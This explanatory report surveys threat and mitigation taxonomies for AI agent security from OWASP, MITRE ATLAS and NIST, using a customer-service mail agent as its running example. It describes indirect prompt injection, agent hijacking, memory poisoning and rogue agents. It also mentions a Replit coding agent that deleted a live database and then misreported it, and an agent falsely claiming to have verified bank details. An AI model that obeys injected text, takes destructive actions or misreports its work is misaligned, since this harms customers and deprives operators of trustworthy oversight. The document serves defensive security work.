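# Threat and mitigation taxonomies for AI agent security

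## What is an AI agent, and what is a threat taxonomy for?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools, data and often memory. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle paperwork. When an agent goes wrong, it may send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice, rather than just give someone a bad answer as a chatbot would. This can happen because the agent works with its owner's access rights and acts on what it reads, much of which comes from strangers.

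Security organisations have responded with threat taxonomies, which are ordered sets of named threats meant to help different people describe the same problem in the same words. Three publishers come up often. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. MITRE is an American non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, standards and voluntary guidelines.

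### The parts of an agent

A company might set up an AI agent to read the mail in its customer service inbox, look up customer records and send replies. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, describes this kind of system as an application that contains a language model, acts for a user and often keeps working after the user has left.

The model produces only text. It follows standing instructions from the company, the operator, which define the job and its limits, and it also takes requests from employees. Tools are functions that the application can run. The office assistant has tools for fetching mail, sending mail and querying the customer database. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and the services they call.

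An agent's short-term memory lasts for one session, while its long-term memory is kept in external storage and persists across tasks. Credentials are the accounts and keys under which its tools run. The assistant logs in to the database with a machine account, and OWASP warns that such accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a human login session. An agent may also be connected to other agents. A larger company might use one agent to sort the mail, another to handle refunds and a coordinating agent to assign the tasks.

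The US government has a similar definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. Larger systems add sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

Suppose now that a customer writes to ask which delivery address the company has on file for her. The task runs roughly like this:

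1. The application assembles a single text from the operator's instructions, a description of the three tools, any notes from memory and the request to deal with new mail.
2. The model outputs a request to fetch the mail. The application runs the mail tool and adds the customer's message to the text.
3. From this longer text the model outputs a request for her record. The application queries the database under the machine account and adds the record.
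4. The model outputs a reply, with a request to send it, and the application sends it.
5. The application may save a note about the exchange in long-term memory, and the note then becomes part of the text in some later task.

The model only takes in text and produces more text, while the application accesses the mailbox and the database. But by step 4, the model's input contains the company's instructions, an email from a stranger and a private record, and the model can call a tool that sends email to anyone. This combination is dangerous, but the company cannot simply remove part of it because the job requires all of it.

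A programmer could leave the model fewer choices by fixing the order of the steps in code and using the model only to word the reply. OWASP describes a range of designs, from hard-coded workflows to fully conversational agents whose next step depends only on the model's reasoning. It considers tool misuse a greater risk towards the conversational end, where a change in the text can change which tool runs next.

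### Why a model can take data for instructions

Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. It works because a language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The operator's order to answer politely and the customer's sentence about her address therefore arrive in the same form. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explained that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

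Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark which parts of the text are data, train models to prioritize the real instructions, and run detectors over incoming material, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can with SQL injection.

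That judgement is about what can be guaranteed, not how often an attack works against a particular agent. Training might make failures rare without making them impossible, and only measurement can show how rare they are.

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model. It is indirect when the agent reads it in content it handles while working, such as an email, a web page or a document. In an example from the NCSC's warning, reported by The Record, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV, and the screening system acts on it as a command to put the applicant through, rather than reading it as part of the document.

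For the office assistant, direct and indirect injection differ in who can carry them out. A direct injection has to come from someone who can give the assistant tasks, normally an employee, while an indirect one can come from anyone who knows the customer service address and requires no action by an employee. If the injected text makes the agent pursue the attacker's aim, for example by sending out another customer's record, this is called agent hijacking.

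The NCSC would prefer developers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than think of this as a kind of code injection. The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. OWASP gives the example of an agent that is allowed to run database queries but doesn't check who is asking, so an attacker with no access to the database can get answers through the agent. Similarly, the office assistant's machine account can open customer records that the sender of an email cannot.

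If nobody can make the deputy reliable, developers should focus on limiting what it can do when it fails. OWASP therefore recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs (least privilege) and separately checking that the person behind a request has the right to make it. That check is harder to apply to an assistant that reads email from the public, because an address in the header may be all that identifies the person behind the request.

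### Threat, vulnerability, risk, mitigation and control

Security writers use these five words loosely in conversation, but a taxonomy depends on keeping their meanings distinct. A single case can illustrate all five.

A threat is something harmful that could happen to the system, such as a stranger writing to the inbox to obtain other customers' records. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed. The office assistant has at least two: a model that does not reliably separate instructions from data, and a machine account that can open every record when the task needs only one. The way its tools combine may be another. OWASP points out that an agent can chain tools in unexpected ways that bypass restrictions each tool enforces correctly by itself. For instance, it could fetch sensitive data with one tool and use another to place that data in a reply that an outsider will see.

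*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats risk as a measure that combines how far a possible event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be. An assistant that can see only opening hours and price lists faces the same threat and has the same vulnerable model as one that can see medical files, but the risk is far smaller. The taxonomy therefore makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, which it treats as too dependent on the application.

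A mitigation is a measure that makes a threat less likely to succeed or limits the damage if it does. The company could restrict the database tool to the record that matches the sender's address, or have an employee approve each outgoing message that contains personal data. A control is a mitigation written as a requirement that an organisation can implement and audit. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA call for limiting an agent's access to what its intended tasks require, and link this to PR.AA-05 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme that many organisations already use. An auditor can compare the agent's access list with its tasks.

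The same agencies also use "control" in another sense. Their "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. They exclude hijacking because they count an agent's actions in response to a prompt injection as instructed, though by the wrong person. An office assistant that leaks a customer's record because of a malicious email has therefore suffered an attack, while one that leaks the same record in a misguided effort to finish its task has caused a control incident. The customer is harmed either way, but the company would have to look for the cause in different places.

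### Four kinds of classification

A team has to work out what could go wrong before it can choose controls. Security engineers call this threat modelling, and OWASP adopts four questions for it from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, how that could fail or be attacked, how to respond, and afterwards whether the response was good enough. A team that answers the second question only from its own imagination may miss threats that others have already found. A taxonomy lists those threats under names that outside testers and suppliers will also recognise.

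The published classifications sort their material in different ways because they serve different readers.

A ranked list of risks, such as one of OWASP's Top 10s, helps a development team with limited time decide where to look first. But the threat that matters most to a particular company may not make the list.

A catalogue of observed techniques lists methods that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated. MITRE's ATLAS, the main one for AI, lets defenders break an incident down into named techniques and compare it with earlier cases.

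A hierarchy of attacker goals groups methods of attack by what the attacker wants to damage. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) takes this form, which suits a designer who knows what needs protecting and wants to see every way it could be attacked. The same method can appear under several goals. For example, the taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under attacks on availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether it does what it should) and privacy, each time with the same identifying number. Comparing taxonomies by their number of entries is therefore not very informative.

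A catalogue of controls lists defensive requirements that managers and auditors can check off. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list one such project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which covers four kinds of system, including agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one type of system.

### Why recent US documents say "SI"

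The newest American guidance uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's stated reason, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

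According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order changes the term but keeps the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which includes spam filters. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, but an "SI agent" in a federal document doesn't have to meet that standard.

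Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), notes that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and expects organisations to manage two vocabularies. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI, so the term's meaning could still change. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "AI", and Giella found both terms on federal websites, sometimes on the same page.

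NIST's publications use both terms. Its March 2025 taxonomy is about "AI systems". NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft has the same title, concentrates on attacks against agents and refers to "SI systems" throughout its summary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for this work, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A search needs both "AI agent" and "SI agent", because the first term will miss some of the current federal guidance and the second will miss nearly everything from before October 2026.

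## How does OWASP classify threats to agents, and which mitigations does it match to them?

OWASP has three lists that apply to agents, each with its own numbering, and the same attack can appear in all three. Its taxonomy of agent threats runs from T1 to T17 and helps a team model the threats to a particular system. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, lists the risks its contributors consider most critical. The older Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications covers anything built on a language model, including chatbots that cannot act.

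### The threat taxonomy

OWASP released *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025 with a list of fifteen threats. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added two more, T16 and T17. The document covers only threats that are new with agents or that agents make worse, and refers readers to OWASP's other guides for the rest.

OWASP starts from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent's model, tools, memory and links to other agents. It also shows other data sources, such as a vector database, which finds stored passages by their meaning. OWASP notes that developers usually build planning, memory and tool use into one program, so a team may not find a separate component for each box in the diagram but can still check whether its agent has each capability.

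OWASP asks six questions about an agent: whether it works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication (checks on the identity of users, tools or services), needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. Each yes adds a group of threats to consider.

| The agent… | Threat | What happens | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| plans its own steps | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plan | Validate plans; have a second model flag large departures from the goal |
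| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent pursues its goal by harmful or forbidden means | Train models to refuse harmful tasks; enforce policy limits; require human confirmation of high-risk actions |
| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did | Keep signed logs that nobody can alter; monitor in real time |
| uses memory | T1 Memory poisoning | False or malicious data enters memory and shapes later decisions | Validate entries; isolate sessions; keep snapshots |
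| | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A plausible falsehood spreads through memory, tools or other agents | Check output against several sources before anyone relies on it |
| uses tools | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to abuse tools it has permission to use | Check calls before they run; limit their rate; log them |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions to gain access | Set narrow permissions; audit changes of role |
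| | T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services | Set quotas and rate limits; monitor load |
| | T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | The agent generates or runs harmful code | Restrict code generation; confine execution; review privileged code by hand |
| | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other | Authenticate agents; validate protocol data; encrypt traffic |
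| | T17 Supply chain compromise | A malicious or outdated model, library or tool becomes part of the agent | Sign components; keep an inventory; restrict untrusted tools |
| relies on authentication | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker acts as a user or as the agent | Validate identities; apply least privilege; watch for unusual behaviour |
| needs people | T10 Overwhelming the human in the loop | Too many requests wear reviewers down | Automate low-risk decisions; save people for high-risk ones |
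| | T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses a person's trust in the agent to mislead them | Limit links in replies; filter manipulated responses |
| works with other agents | T12 Agent communication poisoning | False information enters the messages between agents | Authenticate messages; require agreement on critical decisions |
| | T13 Rogue agents | A compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring | Limit autonomy; control hosting; monitor inputs and outputs |
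| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | An attacker exploits delegation and trust between agents | Restrict delegation; divide up tasks |

The answer to the first four questions is yes for the office assistant that answers customers' emails, and so is the answer to the fifth if an employee approves outgoing messages. The questions therefore rule out only T12, T13 and T14, which leaves fourteen threats to consider. They narrow the list much more for a simple workflow with fixed steps and no memory.

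Tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3) look similar but differ in what the agent had permission to do. In tool misuse, the agent stays within its permissions. If the assistant's database account may open every customer record, opening the wrong one breaks no access rule, so the company has to notice that the pattern of calls makes no sense for the task. In privilege compromise, the attacker gains access that the agent was never supposed to have, so stricter management of roles and permissions can stop it.

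T7 is unusual because it may involve no attacker. OWASP's summary describes an agent that adopts a harmful strategy without direct malicious input, which is close to what the US agencies call a control incident. But the longer description also includes attackers who cause the same behaviour through prompt injection, which the agencies would count as an attack.

Prompt injection has no T number because the LLM list already covers it, but it can lead to many of the numbered threats. OWASP works through the example of an enterprise copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email, files and calendar. OWASP finds eleven of the seventeen threats there, and illustrates eight of them with a case that begins with an indirect prompt injection. The injected text might make the copilot store a false memory (T1), send data out through the calendar tool (T2) or alter customer records in the employee's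 name (T9). Blocking one of these outcomes does not necessarily make the others harder to achieve.

The two additions reflect how developers now build agents from components made by others. T16 covers the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. For T17, OWASP cites a case in which an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into the public code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent. Amazon unknowingly published the instruction in an update that reached thousands of developers, but it failed to run as intended. OWASP seems to have changed its mind about this threat, since version 1.1 still contains a passage explaining that supply chains need no new entry because the LLM list covers them.

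### The six playbooks

OWASP groups its mitigations into six playbooks, one for each question. Each playbook divides its measures into proactive, reactive and detective, but the division is loose. For example, steps to prevent resource exhaustion appear under detection.

Under the memory playbook, software scans each proposed entry for anomalies, records its source and checks it against trusted information before the agent saves it. Sessions stay separate, so one customer's conversation cannot affect another's, and the agent keeps sensitive material only for a limited time. Later, the team watches for memory that changes unusually often and uses snapshots to restore an earlier state. If a customer's email led the office assistant to save a false refund policy, the source record would show where the policy came from, and restoring an earlier snapshot would remove it. The company would still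 have to deal with any refunds it had already paid.

OWASP recommends granting agents access to tools only when they need it and revoking it straight after use. Tools should run in a sandbox, a confined environment with no route to sensitive systems. The application should reset or destroy the sandbox after each run so that nothing malicious can persist. Users should explicitly approve financial, medical and administrative actions. The authentication playbook adds credentials that expire quickly and a ban on agents passing privileges to each other outside predefined workflows. For multi-agent systems, OWASP recommends encrypted and authenticated messages, agreement among agents before high-risk changes, and a way to cut off an agent that misbehaves.

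The reasoning playbook mostly concerns monitoring. A team tracks how often an agent tries to change its goals, blocks unintended changes and logs each time a person overrides the agent. OWASP also suggests flagging cases where someone rejects a high-risk output and later approves it under suspicious conditions.

Several of these playbooks include human approval, which can worsen the threat of overwhelmed reviewers (T10). Each extra approval is another chance to catch an attack, but it also adds to the requests that people learn to approve without checking. OWASP's playbook on people recommends ranking requests by risk, automating the low-risk ones, capping notifications and giving reviewers short explanations. That seems right, but it gives attackers a reason to target the ranking, because a harmful payment that looks routine would skip human review.

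OWASP also relies on second models to check plans, profile behaviour and filter responses. A second model that reads the same malicious email might also be fooled, so it makes a successful attack less likely but cannot rule one out. Restricting a database account to a single record, by contrast, does not depend on any model's judgement. OWASP concedes that some defences are immature, noting that research on deceptive behaviour is at an early stage and that no cryptographic method yet exists for attesting a language model's integrity.

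### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

Because seventeen threats and six playbooks are a lot for a small team, OWASP published a shorter list in December 2025, alongside version 1.1 of the taxonomy. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of research and review. In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), names NIST, the NCSC, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, JPMorgan and Airbus among the participants in a public consultation. An expert review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft also evaluated the list.

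Some of those organisations sell agents, or security products for them. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that two members of its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, sat on the board, and then presents Microsoft products as answers to the risks. Vendors see many of the failures first-hand, so their involvement doesn't discredit the entries, but the list reflects the concerns of a well-informed community with commercial interests.

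The incident evidence is also uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of the ten. The case for ASI01 is EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's Copilot used the victim's permissions to leak data without the victim clicking on anything. They name no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, although they describe leaked credentials and misled operators in general terms.

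The table explains each entry with an invented case from the office assistant's company. Most of the mitigations come from Sotiropoulos, who lists them under prevention and detection rather than by entry. The taxonomy has more specific measures for ASI05 and ASI09. The security vendor Fidelis Security adds human checks on goal changes for ASI01 and a list of permitted destinations for outgoing data for ASI02. The last column gives the nearest threats in the taxonomy. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* reports that OWASP itself links ASI02 to T2, T4 and T16. The other matches are based on comparing the definitions.

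| Entry | Definition | Illustration | Main mitigations | Nearest threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plan | An email makes the assistant collect other customers' addresses instead of answering a question | Treat incoming text as untrusted; filter it; have a person confirm changes of goal | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Told to clear out old drafts, the assistant deletes current ones as well | Narrow tool permissions; approve individual actions; limit where data can go | T2, T4, T16 |
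| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Inherited credentials or delegated trust allow unauthorised access | The refund agent passes its key to the mail-sorting agent, which can now pay refunds | Tie access tokens to one workflow; keep rechecking authorisation | T3, T9, T14 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised outside tool, plugin, agent or update changes the agent's behaviour | A calendar plugin's update makes the assistant copy appointments to a stranger | Use signed components and fixed versions; keep an inventory; sandbox outside tools | T16, T17 |
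| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls does something nobody intended | Asked for a sales chart, the assistant runs a script that deletes the chart folder | Restrict code generation; use a sandbox; review privileged code by hand | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False stored content biases later reasoning and actions | The assistant saves a made-up returns policy and quotes it for weeks | Validate content before storage; isolate and encrypt memory | T1 |
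| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | A fake refund agent joins the system and receives customers' requests | Sign messages; make agents authenticate each other | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows | A stock agent misreads 100 as 0, and an ordering agent buys more | Limit rates; separate agents into segments | T5 |
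| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | An attacker uses people's trust in the agent to get unsafe approvals or information | The assistant wrongly reports that it has verified new bank details, and a clerk approves the payment | Restrict tools; limit links; filter manipulated responses | T10, T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A drifting or compromised agent acts harmfully beyond its scope | An agent that tidies test accounts starts deleting live ones | Monitor for drift and unexpected tool use; cut off suspect agents | T7, T13 |

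Two of these entries were renamed before publication. In drafts, ASI01 was "agent behavior hijack" and ASI06 was "memory and context injection", and some later OWASP material still uses those names.

Several entries are broader than the threats they resemble. T5 concerned falsehoods that agents repeat and build on, whereas ASI08 covers any fault that spreads. Untraceability (T8) has no entry, and logging appears only among the mitigations. This omission makes sense in a list of risks, because missing logs do no damage by themselves, but a company that worked only from the ten headings might be unable to investigate an incident.

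OWASP also classifies some incidents differently in the two lists. The taxonomy uses the Amazon Q case to illustrate supply chain compromise, based on how the instruction got in, while the Top 10 uses it to illustrate tool misuse, based on what the instruction was meant to make the agent do. In another incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and then gave misleading reports about it. The taxonomy lists this under supply chain attacks and attributes it to poor separation of test and live systems and to tools that ran without a sandbox. Sotiropoulos uses it to illustrate rogue agents. His choice seems better, since neither account mentions a compromised outside component.

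Sotiropoulos sorts agents into eight types by their exposure and suggests which of the ten entries to focus on for each, so the numbering is not an order of priority for every company. For an assistant that stays inside one vendor's product, he picks goal hijack, memory poisoning and human trust, and rates the risk as low. For an agent that a company builds in-house, like the office assistant, he picks seven entries, leaving out supply chains, communication between agents and cascading failures. He considers networks of agents that cross company boundaries the most dangerous, and for those he picks communication between agents, cascading failures, supply chains, identity and rogue agents over goal hijack and tool misuse.

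### Least agency

OWASP's agentic Top 10 also introduces a principle called least agency. The security company Aikido summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, another vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value.

The identity company Auth0 distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, from least agency, which limits how freely the agent may act on that access without checking with anyone. Two versions of the office assistant could have identical permissions to read the sender's customer record and send email. One sends its replies immediately, while the other writes a draft and waits for an employee to press send. The second has less agency, and a malicious email would have to get past the employee as well as the model.

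A company could also reduce agency without involving a person. It could hard-code more of the steps, or let the assistant answer only questions about delivery and pass everything else to staff. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, an agent cannot add a new action to itself while running, because any change to its logic requires someone to republish it.

Neither principle can replace the other. OWASP warns, under T9, that an attacker may steal an agent's persistent identity and use it to reach company systems without going through the conversation or its guardrails. Limits on the agent's autonomy would not stop this attacker, but limits on the account's permissions would still apply. Permission limits are not enough when an agent needs a powerful permission for legitimate work. For example, a refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so the company can only control when and how it pays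 them.

Companies use agents largely to get work done without supervision, and every restriction imposed under least agency reduces that benefit. Minimum autonomy is also harder to audit than minimum access, because how much freedom a task requires is partly a matter of opinion.

### What the 2026 LLM list changed for agents

Least agency addresses a problem that the Top 10 for LLM Applications had already named excessive agency. A system has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. Fidelis Security gives the example of a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds because its access token allows both.

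OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026, in which excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The trade publication SC Media gives the full order:

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
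| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The eighth entry has a new name and a broader scope. The 2025 entry dealt with exposure of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. According to Invicti, a web security company, the 2026 entry covers any hidden operational context. For the office assistant, that could plausibly include its tool descriptions and the notes it keeps in memory, which may reveal more about the company than the system prompt does. Invicti also reports that the prompt injection entry now also covers injected text that persists in memory and the damage that follows when a hijacked system can take actions.

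Unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources, climbed four places. It matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can start new tasks by itself. Improper output handling, where software uses a model's output without checking it, fell to last, but it remains a serious weakness for agents that run code. ASI05 overlaps with much of this category.

This was the first edition to use incident data in the ranking. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that data from 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the result and practitioner consensus for three quarters. Practitioners' opinions therefore still determine most of the order. For example, if the ranking were a simple weighted average of ranks, a risk ranked last by practitioners and first in the incident data would score 7.75, which is in the lower half of the list.

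The vote and the incident record sometimes disagreed. Invicti reports that the incident record ranked misinformation far higher than the vote did, and that the two fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted in the release by OWASP (2026), says instead that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Whoever is right, the climb to third place does not seem to depend on one source alone. But incident records are biased toward what people notice and report, and a chatbot's embarrassing mistake is easier to notice than an agent quietly sending out a customer's record.

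Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, concludes that the hardest problems are now outside the model. In Constantin's summary, Wilson advises giving agents read-only tools instead of general connectors, running requests under the user's own limited identity, checking actions against a policy before they reach other systems, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, which sells security software, but his advice agrees with the taxonomy's, and much of it needs no special product.

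### Guidance and a standard for builders

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers how developers can build defences once they know which threats to prioritise. Its topics are secure architectures, identity and access, protection while the agent is running, supply chains and assurance testing, for single agents and groups of agents. Developers can also practise on FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable application from OWASP.

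OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* addresses the narrower problem of how to intervene when an agent is about to act. It describes the hooks that an agent platform exposes and how safety policies act through them. A hook is a point in the agent's run where other software can step in. The policies are declarative, meaning that a company states what it allows and the platform enforces it.

In the office assistant, a hook might come just before the mail tool runs. When the model generates a call to send a reply, the application passes it to the policy software. One of the company's rules forbids any message that contains a record belonging to someone other than the recipient, so the software compares the record's owner with the recipient and stops the email if they don't match. This check stops only what the company thought to forbid. However, it doesn't depend on whether the model was hijacked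 or confused, which is an advantage when nobody can reliably detect prompt injection.

Pillar Security, a founding contributor, argues that a standard is needed because MCP and A2A standardised how agents communicate, but defenders had no common way to intervene. Each security vendor built controls for its own environment, and those controls could not cover an agent that started in a code editor, called an outside tool and finished in an online service. Under ACS, a company should be able to write a rule once and apply it across different agent frameworks.

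The Agent Control Standard (ACS) launched in May 2026 as an open-source project that no single company owns, and OWASP announced on 2 September that it had taken it over. CIO Influence reports that the project also covers common formats for recording what agents do and a live inventory of their components. The roadmap puts sample implementations in version 1. Version 3 would extend MCP and A2A themselves so that a defender could deny or modify an operation. Until then, a company that wants to block a bad action through ACS depends on its agent platform to provide the hook.

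## How does MITRE ATLAS record attacks on agents?

MITRE bases ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), its catalogue for AI, on attacks already carried out, whether on a victim or as a test, whereas OWASP works out what could go wrong from an agent's design. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint effort with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021.

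### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as stealing credentials or getting data out of an organisation. A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. Prompt injection, for example, has direct, indirect and triggered versions. A triggered injection takes effect when a later event sets it off.

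One technique can serve several tactics. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists the abuse of an agent's tools under both execution (getting the system to run something) and privilege escalation (gaining more access). It counts as privilege escalation because an agent may have tools that its users cannot reach directly, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it should help against, usually with a sentence explaining how. Each case study lists the techniques that appeared in one event. Every entry has a permanent number, so two companies can tell whether they are talking about the same thing even if they describe it differently.

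Suppose a malicious email led the office assistant to send out another customer's record. An analyst using ATLAS would record indirect prompt injection, data collection through the agent's tools, and exfiltration (removal of data) through a tool. In OWASP's taxonomy, most of this is tool misuse (T2). The ATLAS record takes longer to write but is more useful to someone reading logs, who can check each technique separately and see which ones the company would have noticed. CyberDefenders recommends reading the published case studies the same way.

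### Technique maturity

In September 2025 MITRE added a label to each technique for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue's change log, defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses) or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
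- **Realized:** an attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

A technique would count as feasible if a researcher used it to make a toy mail agent leak an invented record. It would count as demonstrated if hired testers used it against a company's actual assistant, and as realized once a criminal did so.

The label matters because the case studies mix real attacks with tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's joint research programme with private companies, describes a batch of new cases in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Readers can easily miss the distinction. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, yet its guide opens with an exercise that Microsoft's red team ran against an internal Microsoft model.

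Maturity does not measure frequency. A single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", and a technique may stay at "demonstrated" only because no victim noticed or reported it. A team with little time can reasonably start with the realized techniques, but the others are not necessarily unlikely.

### How agents entered the catalogue

In the early ATLAS cases, attackers mostly targeted models that classify or predict, for example by fooling a malware detector or copying a model through repeated queries. MITRE added many agent techniques in the September 2025 release, which it prepared with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in its contribution, while MITRE's log lists 15 additions in all. The additions include planting false content in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing its credentials,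 and collecting and extracting data through its tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

The first release of 2026 added five more techniques that Zenity contributed to. In three of them, attackers plant bad data where an agent's tools will fetch it, use the tools to find credentials, or use them to destroy data. A fourth, AI agent clickbait, covers web pages designed to lure an agent that browses on someone's behalf. Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical procurement agent and reports no real incident.

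The fifth entry covers attackers who use an AI service's programming interface for their own purposes. It came from the SesameOp case, in which a backdoor (hidden remote access) received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants service. The attack didn't require hijacking an agent, so a company that runs no agents might still need this entry. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial summary of the releases, lists two more additions in February 2026, one for publishing poisoned agent tools and one for breaking out of a sandbox.

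Much of this growth came through Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. For the project's second phase, the Center (2025) planned to add real-world observations to ATLAS and circulate anonymised reports of AI incidents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations took part, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and HCA Healthcare.

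The project also added a maturity filter to the catalogue, began releasing it monthly and set up rapid reports on new incidents. Its work on emulation, in which defenders rehearse a known attack against their own systems, is less advanced for agents. The first scenarios Cunningham and Dotter mention are prompt injections against company chatbots.

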